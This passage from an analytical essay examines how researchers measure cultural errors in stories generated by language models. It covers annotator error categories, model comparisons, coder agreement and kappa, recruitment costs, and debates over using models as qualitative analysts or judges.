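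| Category | What the story contained | What the reader objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Khakhra, a Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast | People usually eat it as a ready-made snack |
| Cliché | Filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian household | Many people there prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" | The city has many fish dishes, each with its own name |

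A cliché relies on what outsiders already associate with the region, while an oversimplification leaves out a distinction that residents would make. A writer who removes local details to avoid clichés could therefore oversimplify more.

For the main study, 108 annotators attended an hour of training, received written examples of each category and answered questions to check their understanding. They then marked the 540 stories. They could record problems outside the categories under "Other", but highlighting passages, like counting words, can't show what a story leaves out.

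The annotators also rated how relatable each story was from 1 to 5, which could capture some of what the marks missed. The ratings averaged 3.25, and their rank correlation with the number of errors was only −0.27, so errors account for about 7% of the variation in how the stories ranked on relatability. Some of the rest may reflect annotators using the scale differently, but a story with few errors can still feel unfamiliar.

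### Too little culture or too many errors

Bhagat and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can fail. It can write generic text with few cultural details, or text with many cultural details that are often wrong. Llama 3.3 is their example of the first. It had the fewest errors per story and the fewest culture-specific items, meaning words for things tied to a culture. Qwen3 is one of their examples of the second. The table adds two models for comparison.

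| Model | Errors per story | Culture-specific items per story | Items per sentence | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |

The figures per sentence don't support choosing Llama as the generic writer. Dividing items per story by items per sentence gives roughly 22 sentences for a Llama story and 34 for a Qwen story. Llama's stories seem to contain fewer items mainly because they are shorter, and both models made about 0.2 errors per sentence. Gemma had by far the fewest items per sentence, although it may write shorter sentences. Counting items per thousand words would show whether sentence length explains the difference.

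The distinction is useful even if Llama is a poor example. If developers tried only to reduce errors, they could succeed by training a model to leave out cultural details. Gemini's results show that reducing one failure doesn't have to increase the other, since Gemini used the most cultural details and misrepresented the smallest share of them.

### Statements about a culture

A reader's comment that only the bride and groom wear a mundavalya is a general statement about a culture. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that researchers who collect such statements can learn only stereotypes. They criticize datasets drawn from online discussions, in which each entry records a belief as generally accepted by some group. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which holds that people create culture as they interact.

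Their argument depends on how a word or habit comes to suggest a kind of person. Someone who asks for "pop" instead of "soda" may be from the American Midwest. Once people notice the pattern, the claim that "Midwesterners say pop" itself becomes cultural knowledge, and people may keep repeating such claims after the facts have changed. Pittsburgh's reputation for being unpretentious, for example, comes from its industrial, working-class past, but many of its residents now work in health care and higher education. Online discussions mainly record what people say about a group, and leave out habits that nobody thinks to mention.

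The same behaviour can also mean different things in different situations. Zhou and colleagues cite research on Asian American high school students who used a "foreign" way of speaking both to accommodate people such as immigrant parents and to mock others at school. A dataset that links the style to a group would miss this difference, just as Ryle's camera would record a wink and a parody of one as the same movement.

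It goes too far to conclude that such statements contain only stereotypes, because a stereotype can also be true. Many Midwesterners do say "pop". The argument also covers only part of language models' training data, which also includes people simply asking for pop, and probably novels in which a family brings betel without anyone explaining the custom. The argument may help explain why a request for "a Vietnamese wedding" produces what outsiders say about Vietnam, but it doesn't show that the model has learned nothing else.

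The argument also counts in part against asking readers to mark errors. Readers judge a story against their own idea of their community, including how they want outsiders to see it. One participant in Pakistan said of pictures without women, "I don't know what they think of us." Objections to traditional clothing may likewise express a wish for the country to look modern, and be weak evidence of what most women wear. When Bhagat and colleagues turned readers' comments into quiz questions, they removed the situation that had prompted each comment.

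Marking errors has an advantage over collecting general statements because readers react to a particular scene and don't have to think of a rule before someone breaks it. The objection to boating at a gurdwara, for example, came up only because a picture showed it. Marked passages can therefore reveal knowledge that online discussions leave out. They are safer to use as evidence of how particular people reacted to a text than as a list of facts about their culture.

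### When readers disagree

In the workshop in Pakistan, one participant described celebrating Nauroz, the spring new year, for ten days in the northern town of Skardu, with egg-breaking contests. Another described music and sports. A third had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If only the third participant had read a story about Nauroz, they might have marked a true detail as an error.

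This is the main objection to relying on readers' judgement. The usual answer in measurement research is to have two people code the same material and calculate how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose two readers check 100 passages and each marks ten as clichés, but only five of these are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, or 90% in total. If each had marked ten passages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

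κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026), two people coded 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures for six kinds of synchronised behaviour. They agreed on 89% of decisions, but the average kappa was only 0.57. Kappa was 0.92 for singing together and 0.25 for moving together in general. A camera could record both, so readers can disagree even about thin descriptions if a category is vague.

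Researchers who use reflexive thematic analysis, which Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, reject tests of agreement between coders and treat their own perspective as a resource for interpretation. Glessmer (2026) quotes Braun and Clarke as rejecting "the notion that coding can ever be accurate". On this view, two researchers with different backgrounds should notice different things, and a high kappa may show only that they have learned to look for the same things. Qadri and colleagues used this approach. Bhagat and colleagues also used it to build their categories, so they did not calculate agreement between coders. They did discuss disagreements until they reached a common view, which fits awkwardly with the idea that no coding is more accurate than another.

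The right approach depends on the claim. One careful reader is enough to show that a sentence about filter coffee can strike a South Indian as an outsider's idea. But the claim that a model makes 5.8 errors per story is a measurement, and it depends on how strict the readers are. Bhagat and colleagues built their categories by interpretation and then used them to count errors, with only one reader per story. Comparisons between models are safer than the totals because each annotator read stories by five of the six models, so a strict annotator would have raised the counts for nearly all of them. Differences between regions may partly reflect how strict the annotators were, because each region had its own.

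High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Two readers from Lahore might wrongly agree that nobody in Pakistan celebrates Nauroz. It would be more useful to record where readers come from and let them discuss their differences. In the study by Ochieng and colleagues, participants marked the stories alone, then met in groups to discuss first the stories they had agreed on and then those they hadn't. They could keep or change their interpretations.

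Discussion can also lead to a better request. In Pakistan, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes because most women dress that way. Another replied that one picture in four could show "a woman from a modern society". Calculating kappa would not have produced that suggestion, which asks for more variety across the pictures without changing any single one.

Some interpretations are better than others even when there is no single correct answer. Geertz thought a good account distinguishes deliberate winks from involuntary twitches and makes unfamiliar behaviour less puzzling. He also warned against trusting an interpretation just because it fits together neatly, since nothing is "so coherent as a paranoid's delusion".

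### Who reads and what it costs

Geertz wrote that, by definition, only a "native" can give a first-order interpretation of a culture. But researchers usually hear from whichever members of a community they can reach. The 24 people whose comments led to the error categories in India were about 24 years old on average, and 17 were men. The 108 annotators were more varied, and at least 76 were women, but they worked with categories based on the first group's comments. In the African study, all 19 participants were between 18 and 44, so nobody older gave a view on kinship, etiquette or respect for elders.

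Recruiting members of a minority doesn't solve the problem by itself, because who counts as a minority depends on the place. A participant from Kashmir explained that showing women in hijabs might add diversity elsewhere in India, but in Kashmir it shows the majority. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim.

Outsiders can help too, since someone who has read hundreds of stories may notice a shared plot that a resident who reads five will miss. But anthropology's history is good reason to be cautious about outsiders' readings. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) points out that anthropologists developed many of their most influential concepts in the service of colonial administration, and often imposed categories that the people they studied had not helped make.

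Fieldwork for thick description takes one to three years, according to Schmer-Galunder. The studies of generated stories are much cheaper. Bhagat and colleagues paid each of 108 annotators ₹1,000 for two hours of work, a total of ₹108,000, or ₹200 per story. At that rate, one reading of each of the 370,000 children's stories that Bhatt and Diaz generated would cost ₹74 million, not including the cost of finding and training readers from 193 countries.

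Discussion adds to the time this work takes. Ochieng and colleagues held three two-hour sessions with each community. If everyone attended, the sessions took 114 hours of participants' time, or about 34 minutes per story, in addition to a week of practice and the marking itself. Researchers have time to do this only for a sample, so they have to choose it well.

### Using language models as interpreters

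Thick description takes a lot of human work, so some researchers have proposed that language models do part of it. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, argue that large organisations rely on numbers because nobody could read millions of detailed accounts. A streaming service, for example, has data on how often someone plays a song but not on why it matters to them. Language models can process such accounts as text, so the researchers suggest using them as "cultural critics at scale", working with human experts. A model would write a coding scheme suited to the material and apply it, while professional coders worked on a sample of it for comparison.

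Kommers and colleagues accept that their plan carries real risks. The system might apply one culture's idea of meaning everywhere and make this harder to notice than a crude number would. If it worked well, a government could use it to search people's private writing for unwelcome opinions. They still think the technology has to exist before anyone can put it to good use.

Other researchers reject the idea in principle, at least for reflexive analysis. In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), writing on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries, argue that such analysis requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of their concerns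 but thinks they don't justify a complete ban, and distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, also argue for critical use instead of rejection.

In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) wants experiments to answer the title's question. Critics of machine analysis ran one in 2024, when Jowsey and other researchers gave interviews from earlier studies to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a thematic analysis. For one study of 33 people, Copilot supplied eight quotations, but it had invented seven and altered the eighth. De Paoli objects that the researchers put all the interviews and all the steps of the analysis in one prompt, and made little attempt to improve the result. The test is also weak evidence about current models.

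De Paoli proposes testing whether a model's analysis comes close enough to a human one. That test is sensible for coding whether people sing at a ritual. It doesn't resolve the objection from the letter's signatories, because reflexive analysis has no single human result to match, and they value the researcher's involvement as well as the findings.

Newer models seem to do better on thin descriptions than on thick ones. Goodall and colleagues had seven models code the ritual texts for 115 features, and the average F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on a ritual's purpose and on movements such as dancing, but below 0.30 on features that require interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. One expert had coded nearly all these features alone, so some low scores may reflect debatable answers in the key. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, are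 no longer the latest.

Ochieng and colleagues tested more recent models as judges, including GPT-5.5, and the results varied greatly between communities. Correlations with people's scores were between 0.82 and 0.89 for stories about the Luo of Kenya. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the Xichangana stories from Mozambique, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points too high on a scale of 100. With only about 40 stories and four readers per community, the correlations are imprecise, but an error of 35 points is still large. It is also consistent with the lenient grades a model gave to answers about Igbo culture.

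It would be safer to have residents define the faults, have models search thousands of stories for them, and then have residents of each community check a sample that includes passages the models left unmarked. A model judge may correctly answer that the bride and groom wear the mundavalya at a Marathi wedding, and still fail to mark a passage in which a guest puts one on.
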